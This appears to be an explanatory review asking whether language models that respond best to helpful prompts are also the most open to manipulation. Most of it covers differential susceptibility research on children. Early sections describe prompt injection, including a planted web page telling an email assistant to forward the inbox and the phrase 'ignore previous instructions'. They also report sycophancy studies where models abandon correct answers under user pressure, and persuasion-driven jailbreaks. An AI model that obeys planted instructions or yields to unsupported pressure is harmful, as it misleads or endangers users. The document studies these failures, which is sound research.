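# Are the Language Models Most Responsive to Good Prompting Also the Most Vulnerable to Manipulation?

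## What is being asked about responsiveness and manipulation?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, change their answers in response to the text people give them. This often helps the user, but it can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a model picks the wrong option on a hard pharmacology question, then switches to the right one after the user pastes in the relevant page of a textbook. On the next question, the model picks the right option first, but the user writes "I think it's B. Are you sure?" without offering a source, and the model switches to B, which is wrong.

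Researchers have measured both kinds of switch in the same model. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested several models on factual questions, adding a sentence that backed a different answer from the model's own and varying who the sentence was attributed to. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 switched to the suggested answer 98% of the time when the sentence cited a trustworthy source, such as a textbook or an expert, and 78% of the time when the user merely asserted it. Claude Opus 5, also from Anthropic, switched far less often, 27% of the time for the source and 21% for the user. Switching less often doesn't by itself make Opus 5 safer, because on half of the questions the model's first answer was wrong and the added sentence pointed to the right one, so keeping the first answer meant missing a correction.

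Are those two models typical? If so, a model that gains more from good prompts, corrections and evidence will also lose more to false claims, hidden instructions and other manipulation. The idea comes from research on child development, where differential susceptibility theory holds that some children are more affected than others by their surroundings, good or bad. The same child may do worst in a harsh home and best in a supportive one. Assary, Krebs and Eley (2023), in *Practitioner Review*, contrast this theory with the older diathesis-stress models, which treat such children as vulnerable to bad conditions but leave out the extra benefit from good ones.

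### Prompts, and attacks by prompt

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine those predictions, and the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. So anything new that a model picks up during a conversation has to come from the prompt, which is all the text it receives before it answers: the user's question, and often also the service provider's standing instructions, earlier turns, documents and search results. The context window is the most text that a model can take in at once. A factual answer can draw on both the weights and the prompt, which may conflict.

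A model trained only on raw text may respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with good responses, so that it follows instructions. Developers usually add training on human ratings. Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with and without this extra training. As tasks grew more complicated, the tuned version kept 94% of its original quality and the untuned version 17%. But when a user argued against its opinions for five turns, the tuned version reversed itself in half of the scenarios, and the untuned version never did. These results roughly fit the hypothesis, but the second is shaky. Jeong's scripts detected opinions by looking for stock phrases, and a model that only rambles may never state an opinion to reverse.

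Sycophancy is giving a user's view more weight than the reasons for it deserve. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy on matters of fact as endorsing a claim because the user appears to support it, when the model would otherwise recognise the claim as false. The user need not mean any harm, and in the pharmacology example may simply be mistaken.

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* describes it as a way round the safety guardrails built into the model. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for the user, such as a line of white text on a web page telling an email assistant to forward the inbox. The term can also cover what users type themselves. Schneier on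 Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* compares the attacker to a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and then tells the clerk to ignore previous instructions and hand over the cash. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, covers both uses. The OECD's summary of it lists direct and indirect prompt injection, and the planted web page is an indirect one.

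Security researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate is easy to misread because it can include requests the model would have complied with anyway. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help with making regulated drugs in 126,000 conversations, some of which used classic persuasion techniques. The models complied 51.3% of the time with persuasion and 35.3% without it. Persuasion therefore added 16 percentage points, and this difference, rather than the 51.3% success rate, bears on how manipulable the models are.

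### Gain and loss

A test of the hypothesis therefore needs a baseline. Give every model the same questions three times: once plain (the neutral prompt), once with helpful context such as a correct source or a clear instruction, and once with manipulative context such as a false claim or a planted command. Score each round out of 100. Then

gain = score with the helpful prompt − neutral score

loss = neutral score − score with the manipulative prompt

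and the hypothesis is that, across models, gain and loss rise together. Three imaginary models show what would count for it and what would count against it.

| Model | Neutral | Helpful | Manipulative | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | 35 | 20 | 25 |
| B | 60 | 65 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 55 | 20 | 5 |

Models A and B fit the hypothesis. A improves with a good prompt and declines sharply with a bad one, while B changes little with either. Model C counts against the hypothesis because it improves as much as A with a good prompt but declines no more than B with a bad one.

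The usual summary of such data is the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. If each model is a point on a graph of loss against gain, r is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when there is no straight-line trend. A and B alone give r = 1, but this is not evidence of a trend, since any two points lie on a line. Adding C lowers r to 0.5, and adding a fourth model that scored 60, 65 and 35, a small gain and a large loss, would lower it to 0. One model like C would refute the claim that no model can have the gain without the loss, but not the weaker claim that there is a trend, because trends have exceptions.

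With few models, r is also very unstable. Jeong scored ten small models on reactivity (how much their output varies when something neutral changes, such as the phrasing or setting) and resilience (how well they hold up under overload, contradictory information and false premises). Across the nine instruction-tuned models, r was −0.41, so the more reactive models tended to be less resilient. But with nine models, chance alone would produce an r at least that far from zero about 27% of the time. To pass the conventional 5% threshold, r would have to reach about 0.67 in either direction. Adding the tenth model, an untuned Llama, changes r to −0.70, which passes the threshold.

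However, that one extra model did very badly under overload but got full marks on false premises, the closest of the three stresses to manipulation. Across the nine tuned models that Jeong lists, reactivity has almost no correlation with the false-premise scores alone (r is about 0.02). Reactivity is also different from gain, since a model can vary its output a great deal without improving it.

The neutral score enters both gain and loss, with opposite signs, which pushes r downwards. If a model happens to score five points too low on the plain questions, its gain comes out five points too large and its loss five points too small. If the three scores are unrelated and vary equally from model to model, r comes out at −0.5 rather than 0. Taking the baseline for gain from one half of the questions and the baseline for loss from the other half removes the part of this bias that is due to luck.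 Ceilings also distort r, because a model that scores 95 on the plain questions can gain at most 5 points but could lose 95. A correlation near zero may therefore hide a real link between gain and loss.

Researchers also have to decide which prompts count as helpful. How well a claim is supported doesn't settle whether it is true, since a textbook can be wrong and a user who gives no argument can be right. Shapira and colleagues therefore judge whether a change of answer was warranted by the support available at the time, regardless of which answer is correct. Gain and loss measure outcomes, so they only make sense if the helpful context is both well supported and true.

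Existing tests differ on this point. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) compares a plain question with versions that add unsupported pressure, a passage of information, or both, and fixes the target answer for each version in advance. The passages are deliberately counterfactual, and the model gets credit for following them. This fairly tests whether a model uses the information it is given, but it doesn't measure gain, because the benchmark keeps only questions the model already answered correctly.

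*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) comes closer. It tests four small open models, counting how often genuine evidence turns a wrong answer into a right one and how often a user's unsupported guess, followed by "Are you sure?", turns a right answer into a wrong one. It also presents the same evidence as the user's own claim, to test whether the source of the evidence affects the models' answers.

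Every model must also face the same questions, because a researcher who tested one model on familiar facts and another on hard puzzles would mostly be measuring the difference between the tasks. In a comparison of eight models, *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found that the kind of task explained far more of the variation in yielding than the model family did. All eight almost always held on to well-established facts, whatever the pressure. The choice of tactic made little difference. The models adopted the user's answer 15.0% of the time under plain repetition and slightly less often under emotional appeals.

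### Across models and inside one model

Suppose the three-prompt test is run on forty models, and gain and loss do rise together. A company choosing between models could take that as a warning that the most responsive candidate needs the closest security testing. But the result would not show that responsiveness makes a model vulnerable, because the models would also differ in size, age, training data and developer, and any of these might push gain and loss in the same direction. Shapira and colleagues point out one such explanation for their own comparison. A model that is very confident in its first answer is less likely to change it, whether the challenge comes from a textbook or a user, so differences in confidence alone would make the two adoption rates rise and fall together across models.

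Within-model evidence avoids this problem by changing one thing about a single model and checking whether both behaviours change. The same researchers added instructions warning the model against deferring to the user, with no mention of other sources. On two open-weight models, they also tried activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs. The models adopted fewer of the user's claims, but also fewer claims from reliable sources. The two drops correlated at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open-weight ones. Because these correlations are between changes within a given model, differences between models in size or confidence cannot explain them. They are better evidence of a link than the contrast between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, but they leave open whether the interventions made the models less ready to change their answers at all or worse at telling good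 reasons from bad.

The two kinds of evidence can support opposite conclusions. If the companies that build the most responsive models also spend the most on defending them, gain and loss could look unrelated across the market, even if making any single model more responsive still increased its loss. The market-wide figure would then badly mislead a developer deciding how to train the next version. Conversely, a link found by altering one model is weak evidence of how forty finished products would rank.

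### Has anyone applied the theory to language models?

As of December 2026, searches of preprint archives, PubMed and the wider web found no published study that applies differential susceptibility theory to language models, though some work is closely related.

The closest work in spirit is *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026), which borrows the idea of gene-environment interaction from behavioural genetics, treating a model's weights as its genes and its prompt and setting as its environment. Four models played agents trying to survive in a simulated economy under different personas (descriptions of a role to play). Mistral 7B survived 95% of the time as a "Citizen" and 15% of the time as a "Merchant", while Claude Haiku stayed steady across personas. These two look a lot like models A and B.

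But the theory about children needs conditions that are better or worse in themselves, such as a neglectful home. Jeong explains the swings by how well a persona fits a model's dispositions, so a persona such as the merchant might ruin one model and suit another. Jeong's index of sensitivity to personas also subtracts the worst result from the best, so it doesn't separate gains from losses. The paper cites none of the developmental work on differential susceptibility.

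Other papers resemble this question mostly in vocabulary. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) uses "susceptibility" for how strongly context sways a model's output. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) measures a different susceptibility, to personas, in fifteen models and finds the highest score only 1.6 times the lowest. Differences that small would make a correlation hard to detect. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) observes that adapting to context is desirable in some applications and not in others, but it does not predict that the same models will adapt in both.

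The comparison by Shapira and colleagues, who came to it from the study of sycophancy, is the closest thing to a test of that prediction. But its rate of following a reliable source combines questions the source gets right with questions it gets wrong, so a high rate is a sign of responsiveness but does not measure gain.

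## What does differential susceptibility research say about children?

Two groups of researchers reached differential susceptibility separately in the 1990s, one while studying childhood illness and the other through evolutionary theory.

The research on illness came first. Stress seemed to make infections only slightly more likely, and Boyce and colleagues (1995), in *Psychobiologic Reactivity to Stress and Childhood Respiratory Illnesses*, suspected this was because children respond to stress so differently. They gave 137 children aged three to five a series of demanding tasks, recorded changes in their heart rate and blood pressure, and measured the stress in their day care. A nurse then examined the children every week for six months. Stress on its own had no link with respiratory illness. But children whose blood pressure reacted strongly fell ill more often than less reactive children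 when stress was high, and less often when it was low. A second study, which followed 99 five-year-olds starting school and measured changes in their immune cells instead, found the same pattern. The standardised interaction effects, which measure how far reactivity changed the link between stress and illness, were 0.35 and 0.51, medium and large by the usual conventions, though both samples were small.

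Boyce and colleagues still focused mainly on harm, concluding that perhaps only some children are susceptible to the health effects of adversity. Cohen (1995), commenting in the same journal, described reactivity as a potential vulnerability factor.

Jay Belsky, a developmental psychologist, argued in 1997 that evolution should have made some children more open than others to their parents' influence, whether good or bad. Belsky, Bakermans-Kranenburg and van IJzendoorn turned this into a testable theory in *For Better and For Worse* (2007). In *Differential susceptibility to the environment* (2011), Ellis, Boyce, Belsky and colleagues tried to combine Belsky's line of work with Ellis and Boyce's.

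On the diathesis-stress view, an irritable infant suffers more than others in a harsh home but does only as well as they do in a kind one. Differential susceptibility predicts that the infant will also suffer more in the harsh home but will do better than others in the kind one. Vantage sensitivity means that some people benefit more than others from support, regardless of how adversity affects them. De Villiers, Lionetti and Pluess (2018), in *Vantage sensitivity*, treat it as one half of differential susceptibility and diathesis-stress as the other.

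Scientific American's *On the Trail of the Orchid Child* explains that Boyce and Bruce Ellis borrowed the popular names for the two kinds of child from Swedish in 2005. A dandelion child gets by almost anywhere, while an orchid child does very badly with neglect and very well with good care. Belsky and colleagues leave open whether sensitivity comes in distinct types, as the names suggest, or in degrees.

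### Why would evolution produce both?

Parents raise children for a future they cannot foresee. Belsky argued that if every child were equally malleable, a wrong guess about that future could harm them all. Having both malleable and fixed children spreads that risk, a strategy biologists call bet-hedging.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose a malleable child leaves four surviving children when the parents guess right and an average of half a child when they guess wrong, while a fixed child leaves 1.5 either way. Over one right guess and one wrong one, an all-malleable family line multiplies by 4 × 0.5 = 2, and an all-fixed line by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A line that always produces half of each multiplies by 2.75 × 1 = 2.75. The mixed line grows the most because it avoids the worst generation, even though malleable children leave more surviving children on average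 than fixed ones.

*Differential Susceptibility*, a page on van IJzendoorn's website, strengthens the argument by pointing out that siblings share half their genes. Malleable children who do well therefore also help to pass on their fixed siblings' genes, and when the parents have guessed wrong, the fixed children do the same for their malleable siblings.

Malleability must also have some disadvantage, or malleable children would have replaced the fixed ones. Del Giudice (2017), in *The Evolution of Interaction Shape in Differential Susceptibility*, suggests that staying adaptable is physically demanding and that early cues about the future environment are unreliable. The mixture of malleable and fixed children may also persist because malleability is most advantageous when it is rare. Researchers still debate whether natural selection favours such differences at all.

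In *Biological sensitivity to context* (2005), Boyce and Ellis gave early experience a larger role, proposing that both very harsh and very supportive early environments make children's stress responses more reactive, while moderate ones make them less reactive. On this account, a child becomes an orchid partly because of its early environment, whereas bet-hedging would produce both orchids and dandelions in the same home.

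### Where the lines cross

Researchers test for the pattern with a regression, an equation fitted to data on many children:

y = b0 + b1x + b2g + b3xg

Here y is an outcome such as self-control, where higher scores are better, and x is the quality of the environment. The marker g is 1 for children in the supposedly sensitive group and 0 for the rest. Each extra point of environmental quality adds b1 to the outcome of a less sensitive child and b1 + b3 to that of a sensitive one. The gap between the groups is b2 + b3x, so their lines cross where the gap is zero, at x = −b2/b3.

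If homes are scored from 0 (harsh) to 10 (excellent), and b1 = 0.2, b2 = −4 and b3 = 0.8, the lines for sensitive children and other children cross at 5. Sensitive children are 4 points below the others at 0 and 4 points above them at 10. Changing b2 alone produces the two rival patterns.

| b2 | Lines cross at | Sensitive group at 0 | Sensitive group at 10 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 5 | 4 behind | 4 ahead | Differential susceptibility |
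| −8 | 10 | 8 behind | Level | Diathesis-stress |
| 0 | 0 | Level | 8 ahead | Vantage sensitivity |

If 5 counts as a neutral home, the sensitive children in the first row gain 5 points in the best home and lose 5 in the worst, while the other children gain and lose 1. The three-prompt test measures the same gain and loss in language models.

The crossing point is a ratio of two estimates, so it is often very uncertain, especially when b3 is small. *Cumulative genetic score of KIAA0319 affects reading ability in Chinese children* addresses this by rewriting the equation to estimate the crossing point directly. To support differential susceptibility, the crossing point's confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) should lie inside the observed range of environments. Some researchers distinguish strong and weak forms of each pattern. In *The Moderating Role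 of the DYX1C1 Gene*, the strong form requires b1 to be zero, so that the environment has no effect on the less sensitive group. The worked example is a weak form because its b1 is not zero.

Belsky and colleagues add that the marker must be unrelated to the environment, because irritable infants may provoke harsh parenting, or harsh parenting may make infants irritable. The marker should also be unrelated to the outcome overall. In the example, this holds if homes are spread evenly around 5, because the sensitive group's losses and gains then cancel out.

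This last condition may be too strict. Del Giudice argues that evolution would usually push the crossing point towards the good end. Individuals who can't adjust do best with traits suited to good environments, because they can have more offspring there. Fixed children should therefore already be fairly well matched to good homes, so malleable children should have less of an advantage there. A common index is the share of the area between the two lines that lies on the good side of the crossing. It is 0 for diathesis-stress, 0.5 for a symmetrical crossover and 1 for vantage sensitivity. The mean was 0.38 in the published interactions that Del Giudice collected, which would move the crossing in the worked example only from 5 to about 5.6. This modest shift fits the theory, but allowing lopsided crossovers also makes it harder to tell differential susceptibility from diathesis-stress.

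### What happens when only half the scale is measured?

If a study of the same imaginary children includes only homes from 0 to 5, the sensitive group starts behind and catches up at the top, which looks like diathesis-stress. If it includes only homes from 5 to 10, the result looks like vantage sensitivity. Many studies have compared maltreated children with other children. Chhangur, Weeland and colleagues (2012) object in *ORCHIDS* that an absence of maltreatment is not the same as warmth. Similarly, a security test that only attacks a language model doesn't measure how the model responds to good prompting.

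A limited outcome scale can also make differential susceptibility look exactly like diathesis-stress. If b0 is 10 in the worked example, both groups score 11 where their lines cross. If 11 is also the questionnaire's best possible score, meaning "no problems", the sensitive children can match the others but never score higher. This is a serious objection to studies that count only tantrums, anxieties and other problems, because their scales cannot distinguish a child who is doing unusually well from one who merely has no problems.

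### Temperament and parenting

Much of the early evidence concerned irritable and fearful infants. Belsky and colleagues single out two studies that each found, in a single sample, that such children did worse than others with poor parenting and better with good parenting. Feldman, Greenbaum and Yirmiya (1999) found that nine-month-olds who showed a lot of negative emotion were the least compliant at age two if they and their mothers had been poorly attuned to each other. If they had been well attuned, these children later showed more self-control than placid infants did. Kochanska, Aksan and Joy (2007) found that fearful toddlers with forceful fathers were the most likely to cheat in a game nearly two years later, while those with supportive care followed the rules best.

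The main meta-analysis, *Differences in sensitivity to parenting depending on child temperament* (2016), by Slagt, Dubas and colleagues, pooled 235 effect sizes from 84 studies that followed children over time. Children with a difficult temperament, who as infants cried easily and were hard to soothe, suffered more from negative parenting and benefited more from positive parenting than other children did. Differential susceptibility theory predicts this pattern, which appeared in social and cognitive competence as well as in behaviour problems. Negative emotionality, a narrower trait, identified susceptible children only when researchers had measured it in infancy. The results for surgency (roughly, how outgoing and active a child is) and effortful control gave little support to any of the three theories.

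Eves, Nearchou and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Interactions between infant characteristics and parenting factors rarely replicate across cohorts*, using combined records on more than 30,000 children from Britain, Ireland, Australia and the United States. They ran 16 analyses, pairing two infant characteristics (temperament and birthweight) with two kinds of parenting (stimulating and sensitive) and four outcomes at about age five. For each analysis, they fitted the rival models and chose the one that best balanced accuracy and simplicity. Differential susceptibility was the best model in none of the 16, diathesis-stress in four and vantage sensitivity in two. In the other ten, the best model was additive, meaning that the infant characteristic and parenting both mattered, but neither changed the effect of the other.

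The interactions that did appear were tiny. An increase of one standard deviation in sensitive parenting was associated with an increase of 0.18 standard deviations in freedom from anxiety and similar problems. For a child whose birth weight was one standard deviation below average, the associated increase was about 0.20 standard deviations.

Eves and colleagues suggest that their scales may have hidden the pattern, because their behaviour questionnaires don't measure anything better than "no problems". In the British data, scores for anxiety and similar problems run from six standard deviations below the mean to only one above it. But half of the 16 analyses used intelligence tests, which can distinguish among high scorers, and differential susceptibility was not the best-supported model in any of those either. Some researchers expect the theory to apply less to intelligence than to behaviour,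 though the 2016 meta-analysis found differential susceptibility in both.

Differences in how researchers measure parenting don't explain the conflict either. The meta-analysis found stronger interactions in studies that observed parents than in those that relied on questionnaires. But when Eves and colleagues replaced mothers' reports with observers' reports in the three cohorts that had them, the best-supported model changed in six of the 16 analyses, and never to differential susceptibility.

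The large study deserves more weight on how common the pattern is, because it ran the same analyses on every cohort and the main ones were preregistered. Its results don't rule out the pattern in particular groups of children or with better markers. *Sensory processing sensitivity as a marker of differential susceptibility to parenting*, by Slagt, Dubas and colleagues, found that the effects of parenting on 264 Dutch kindergartners varied with their sensory processing sensitivity, a tendency to notice and react to subtle stimuli, but not with their negative emotionality. Assary and colleagues report that the highly sensitive children in that study developed more behaviour problems with negative parenting and fewer with positive parenting.

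Studies of physiological reactivity have also continued to find crossovers. Assary and colleagues describe one in which children with high levels of the stress hormone cortisol had worse social and cognitive outcomes than other children under high adversity and better ones under low adversity. In another, researchers scanned the brains of 45 adolescent girls while they experienced social exclusion. Girls whose brains responded strongly had more depressive symptoms if their relationship with their parents was stressful and especially few if it was supportive. In a sample this small, a few unusual cases could produce such a result.

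### Randomised interventions

In all these studies, a child's temperament could have influenced how the parents behaved. Experiments avoid this by assigning families to a programme at random. De Villiers and colleagues describe a South African trial, with 279 mothers and children, of a home-visiting programme meant to make children more securely attached to their mothers. Researchers also recorded each child's version of 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of DNA that affects the brain chemical serotonin. Among children with the short version, 84% were securely attached with the programme and 58% without it. Among those with the long version, the figures were 71% and 70%.

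A second trial tested a programme for children at high risk of behaviour problems and followed them from age five to 25. Among 242 European-American participants, some had a particular variant of a stress-hormone gene. Of those with the variant, 18% of those who had been in the programme had a behavioural disorder at 25, compared with 75% of those who had not. For participants without the variant, the rates were 56% and 57%.

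De Villiers and colleagues count both results as vantage sensitivity, because the trials compared help with no help and put nobody in a worse environment. Yet in both trials, the group that did worse without help did better with it. In the South African trial, children with the short version were 12 points behind the others without the programme and 13 points ahead with it. A third trial, with 174 mothers, looks more like pure vantage sensitivity. Researchers rated the babies' irritability soon after birth. Among children whose mothers were securely attached, very irritable babies had a 97% chance of secure attachment after a parenting programme, compared with 57% for moderately irritable babies. Without the programme, irritability made no difference.

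No one can ethically assign children to harsh parents, so trials of this sort test only the effects of good parenting. In *Children's differential susceptibility to parenting*, Slagt, Dubas and colleagues (2017) instead gave the same children both negative and positive feedback in role-plays with puppets. It was the first direct experimental test of whether the children who respond most to bad treatment also respond most to good treatment. Negative emotionality made no difference to the children's reactions. Looking at individual children, the researchers found a "vulnerable" group but no "susceptible" one. Puppet feedback is a very weak stand-in for years of parenting, so the result is only weak evidence about upbringing.

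### The candidate-gene dispute

Two of the three programme trials depend on candidate genes, which researchers choose in advance because of what the genes do in the body. They then test whether people with a particular variant respond differently to their surroundings. Belsky and colleagues also relied on candidate-gene research. Their examples include a study of 47 twins that examined a variant of DRD4, a gene for a receptor for the brain chemical dopamine. Children with the variant had the most behaviour problems if their mothers were insensitive and the fewest if their mothers were sensitive.

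Splitting 47 children by gene and by mother leaves about a dozen in each group on average. Detecting an interaction takes a far larger sample. In an evenly divided study, it takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Small studies miss most real interactions, and the interactions they do report are more likely to be flukes or exaggerations, particularly if journals prefer positive results.

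Studies with larger samples have weakened the case for the candidate genes. In the best-known test, summarised in *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders*, Border and colleagues (2019) examined 18 of the most studied candidates and found little evidence that any was linked to depression. By then, according to *Major Depressive Disorder*, a review of the genetics of depression, researchers had published more than 1,500 studies of over 200 candidate genes, with conflicting results. An expert panel at the US National Institute of Mental Health recommended abandoning candidate-gene studies of psychiatric and behavioural traits in favour of large genome-wide searches.

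Differential susceptibility is compatible with a gene showing no overall link with depression. If carriers of a variant do worse in bad homes and better in good ones, the two effects can cancel out. The decisive studies are therefore those that test the interaction between gene and environment. Border and colleagues also tested for such interactions and found no clear evidence of them.

The longest argument is over 5-HTTLPR, the variant in the South African trial. In 2003 Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events raised the risk of depression more in people with its short version. Åslund and Nilsson (2018) review the later evidence in *Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences*. Meta-analyses of five and 14 studies found no interaction between the variant and stress, while one of 81 studies found a highly significant one. A later update, with 51,449 participants,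 put the odds ratio for the interaction at 1.18, a small effect. Then a group of research teams pooled their original data and concluded that any interaction must be modest and observable only in limited situations. Pooling the original data is the best way to settle such a question, because researchers can apply the same analysis to every sample instead of combining the results each team chose to publish.

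Åslund and Nilsson suggest that the results conflict because most studies never measured good environments. A "low-stress" comparison group may contain many children from excellent homes or very few, and under differential susceptibility that difference would change the result. This explanation is plausible, but it could be used to excuse almost any failure to replicate. Their own study measured both good and bad family environments in samples of 1,457 and 191 Swedish adolescents. They found interactions, but these were distinctly weaker for depression than for delinquency, and some depended on the adolescents' sex as well as on two features of their families. Testing so many combinations makes it more likely that some results will be positive by chance.

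Pooled evidence on children also supports differential susceptibility. *Individual differences in sensitivity to positive home environment* cites meta-analyses in which children with certain serotonin and dopamine gene variants did worse than others in bad environments and better in good ones. But pooling small studies doesn't make their findings reliable if studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

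### Polygenic scores and identical twins

Newer work adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants into a polygenic score. Robert Keers and colleagues built one for sensitivity by studying identical twins, who have the same genes, so any difference between them must come from their separate experiences or from measurement error. If certain variants make people more responsive to experience, twins who carry those variants should differ more from each other. Keers and colleagues searched the genome for variants associated with large differences within pairs, and combined about 20,000 of them into a score that they could calculate for any child. An advantage of this method is that researchers don't have to decide beforehand which experiences matter, or whether they are good or bad.

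Assary and colleagues report that, as the theory predicts, negative parenting went with more emotional problems and positive parenting with fewer among children with high scores. Parenting had little effect on children with low scores. Keers and colleagues also applied the score to 973 children in treatment for anxiety. De Villiers and colleagues report that 70.9% of high scorers recovered after individual therapy, 55.5% after group therapy and 41.6% after a brief programme led by their parents. Low scorers did about equally well with all three. Every child in the comparison received some form of help, so the therapy results bear only on the theory's claim that more sensitive children benefit more from good conditions.

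These results are better evidence for differential susceptibility than the candidate gene findings, though they come from a single score. As of 2023, Assary and colleagues knew of no study that had compared genetic scores, personality questionnaires and physiological markers, so it is unclear whether the three measures identify the same children.

Studies that search many genes at once still have trouble replicating their results. *A genetic study of immunity in depression and interactions with childhood maltreatment* (2026) looked for immune-system genes that changed the link between maltreatment and depression. It found 717 such interactions across five kinds of abuse and neglect in a first sample of 749 people. In a second sample of 509 people, almost none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. At a looser threshold, 75 of the 717 (roughly 10%) passed, compared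 with the 5% or so expected by chance. Even a solid replication would not have favoured differential susceptibility over diathesis-stress, because the study measured maltreatment but not good care.

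## Are the same children sensitive to every kind of influence?

Even a clear crossover between groups doesn't show that any single child responds both ways. In the worked example, sensitive children gained an average of 5 points in the best home and lost 5 in the worst, compared with a neutral home. These averages would be the same whether every sensitive child gained 5 in the best home and lost 5 in the worst, as the theory supposes, or half gained 10 in the best home and lost nothing in the worst, while the other half gained nothing and lost 10. Each child grows up in only one home, so a study that compares different children can't distinguish these possibilities. In the second case, a child who had thrived on good care would be less at risk from bad care than the rest of the sensitive group.

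Sensitivity may also depend on the kind of influence. It is domain-general if the children most affected by their parents are also the most affected by friends, teachers and childcare, and domain-specific if different children are most affected by each. Describing children as orchids or dandelions suggests that sensitivity is a general trait, but for years researchers mentioned the question only in passing.

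The same question applies to language models, because good prompts and attacks often differ in more than quality. A textbook page pasted in by a user affects the model's answer, while a command hidden on a web page may trigger an action. If sensitivity is domain-specific, we can infer little about a model's response to the command from its response to the textbook page.

### Scoring each child's influence on a trend

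*Differential susceptibility 2.0* (Belsky, Zhang and Sayler, 2021) examined whether the children who gained most from good childcare were also the ones who suffered most from long hours in it. It looked at two known effects of childcare in a study of 1,364 American children born in 1991. At four and a half, children who had received better care did better on tests of letters, words and simple maths, and those who had spent more hours in care had more behaviour problems. Both effects were small.

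Nobody can observe how the same child would have turned out in different care. Belsky and colleagues therefore used influence statistics, which analysts normally use to find outliers. They fitted the trend to all the children, then refitted it without each child in turn. A child's score was positive if the trend became weaker without them and negative if it became stronger. Their statistic, DFBETAS, divides the change in the slope by the slope's standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. If the slope is 0.30 with a child and 0.29 without, and the standard error is 0.05, the child scores 0.2. They treated this score as the child's susceptibility to the effect.

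The scores for the two effects were unrelated (r = −0.01). Among children in the top or bottom third on both, about half were in opposite thirds. The children whose behaviour seemed to suffer most from long hours tended to have better-educated mothers and higher family incomes. This may have more to do with their homes than with any trait of theirs, since a child who gets a lot of attention at home loses more by spending the day elsewhere.

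To check that their method could detect general sensitivity, Belsky and colleagues compared the effects of good care on early academic skills and on language. The same children proved most susceptible to both. But this check is weaker than it looks. In a simple regression, a child's influence on the slope is roughly proportional to

(x − average x) × (y − predicted y)

where x is the quality of the child's care and y is the child's test score. A child in average care scores about zero, however sensitive that child may be. A child who would have read early anywhere gets a high score just by attending an excellent nursery. In the check, x was the same for both outcomes, and children who are ahead in reading are usually ahead in language too. The two sets of scores would therefore correlate even if every child responded to care identically.

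The method could also miss a general trait. Suppose that raising the quality of care by one standard deviation improves skills by 0.1 standard deviations on average, and that this effect varies between children with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose also that the effect of long hours on behaviour is the same size and varies just as much, that hours and quality are unrelated, and that the children most sensitive to one are exactly those most sensitive to the other. The influence scores would correlate at only about 0.01, because nearly all of each score reflects other differences between children. A sample of 1,364 is too small to distinguish that from zero. The childcare result is therefore very weak evidence for domain-specific sensitivity. Belsky and colleagues present it as a demonstration of the method and warn against generalising from it.

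They also gave 449 of the children a genetic score based on three candidate genes. Children who were highly susceptible to both effects had the highest scores, but the score explained only 2.5% of the variation in susceptibility. Two of the three genes were 5-HTTLPR and DRD4, and findings about both have held up poorly in larger studies.

A follow-up by Zhang, Schlomer and colleagues (2021), *Environmental harshness and unpredictability*, applied the method to the same families and got a different answer. Harshness meant a low income for the size of the family. Unpredictability meant house moves, changes of father figure and changes in the parents' jobs during the child's first five years. The outcomes were the mother's depression, how sensitively she treated the child, and how many sexual partners the child had had by age 15. For each outcome, people susceptible to harshness also tended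 to be susceptible to unpredictability, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.35. About a third of the sample was in the same extreme third on both, either top or bottom, and 16% to 18% were in the top third on one and the bottom third on the other. By chance, each of these two groups would contain 22% of the sample.

The formula gives a simpler explanation for this result than a general trait. Harsh homes also tended to be unpredictable (the two measures correlated at 0.32), and both susceptibility scores used the same outcome. Even if nobody differed in susceptibility, the scores would correlate at about 0.33, assuming the measures followed roughly bell-shaped distributions. When the outcomes differed as well, as in a comparison of harshness's effect on depression with unpredictability's effect on parenting, the correlation fell to 0.06 or less, which the formula also predicts. Zhang and colleagues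 had expected some overlap because the two conditions go together, and they acknowledge that their susceptibility scores partly reflect measurement error.

### Parents and friends

Sayler (2023), in *Differential Susceptibility to Parenting, Peers and Early-Life Threat and Deprivation*, applied the same method to the same sample and found a moderate positive link between susceptibility to parenting and susceptibility to peers, though a substantial minority of adolescents didn't fit the pattern. If adolescents with good parents also tend to have good friends, part of that link is also an artifact of the calculation.

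However, a study of 1,313 Israeli twins aged 11 found that those who were sensitive to their parents were not necessarily sensitive to their peers (Markovitch and Knafo-Noam, 2021, *Sensitivity, but to which environment?*). The study used separate markers for sensitivity to parents and to peers, and confirmed that these markers changed how strongly the environment affected the adolescents.

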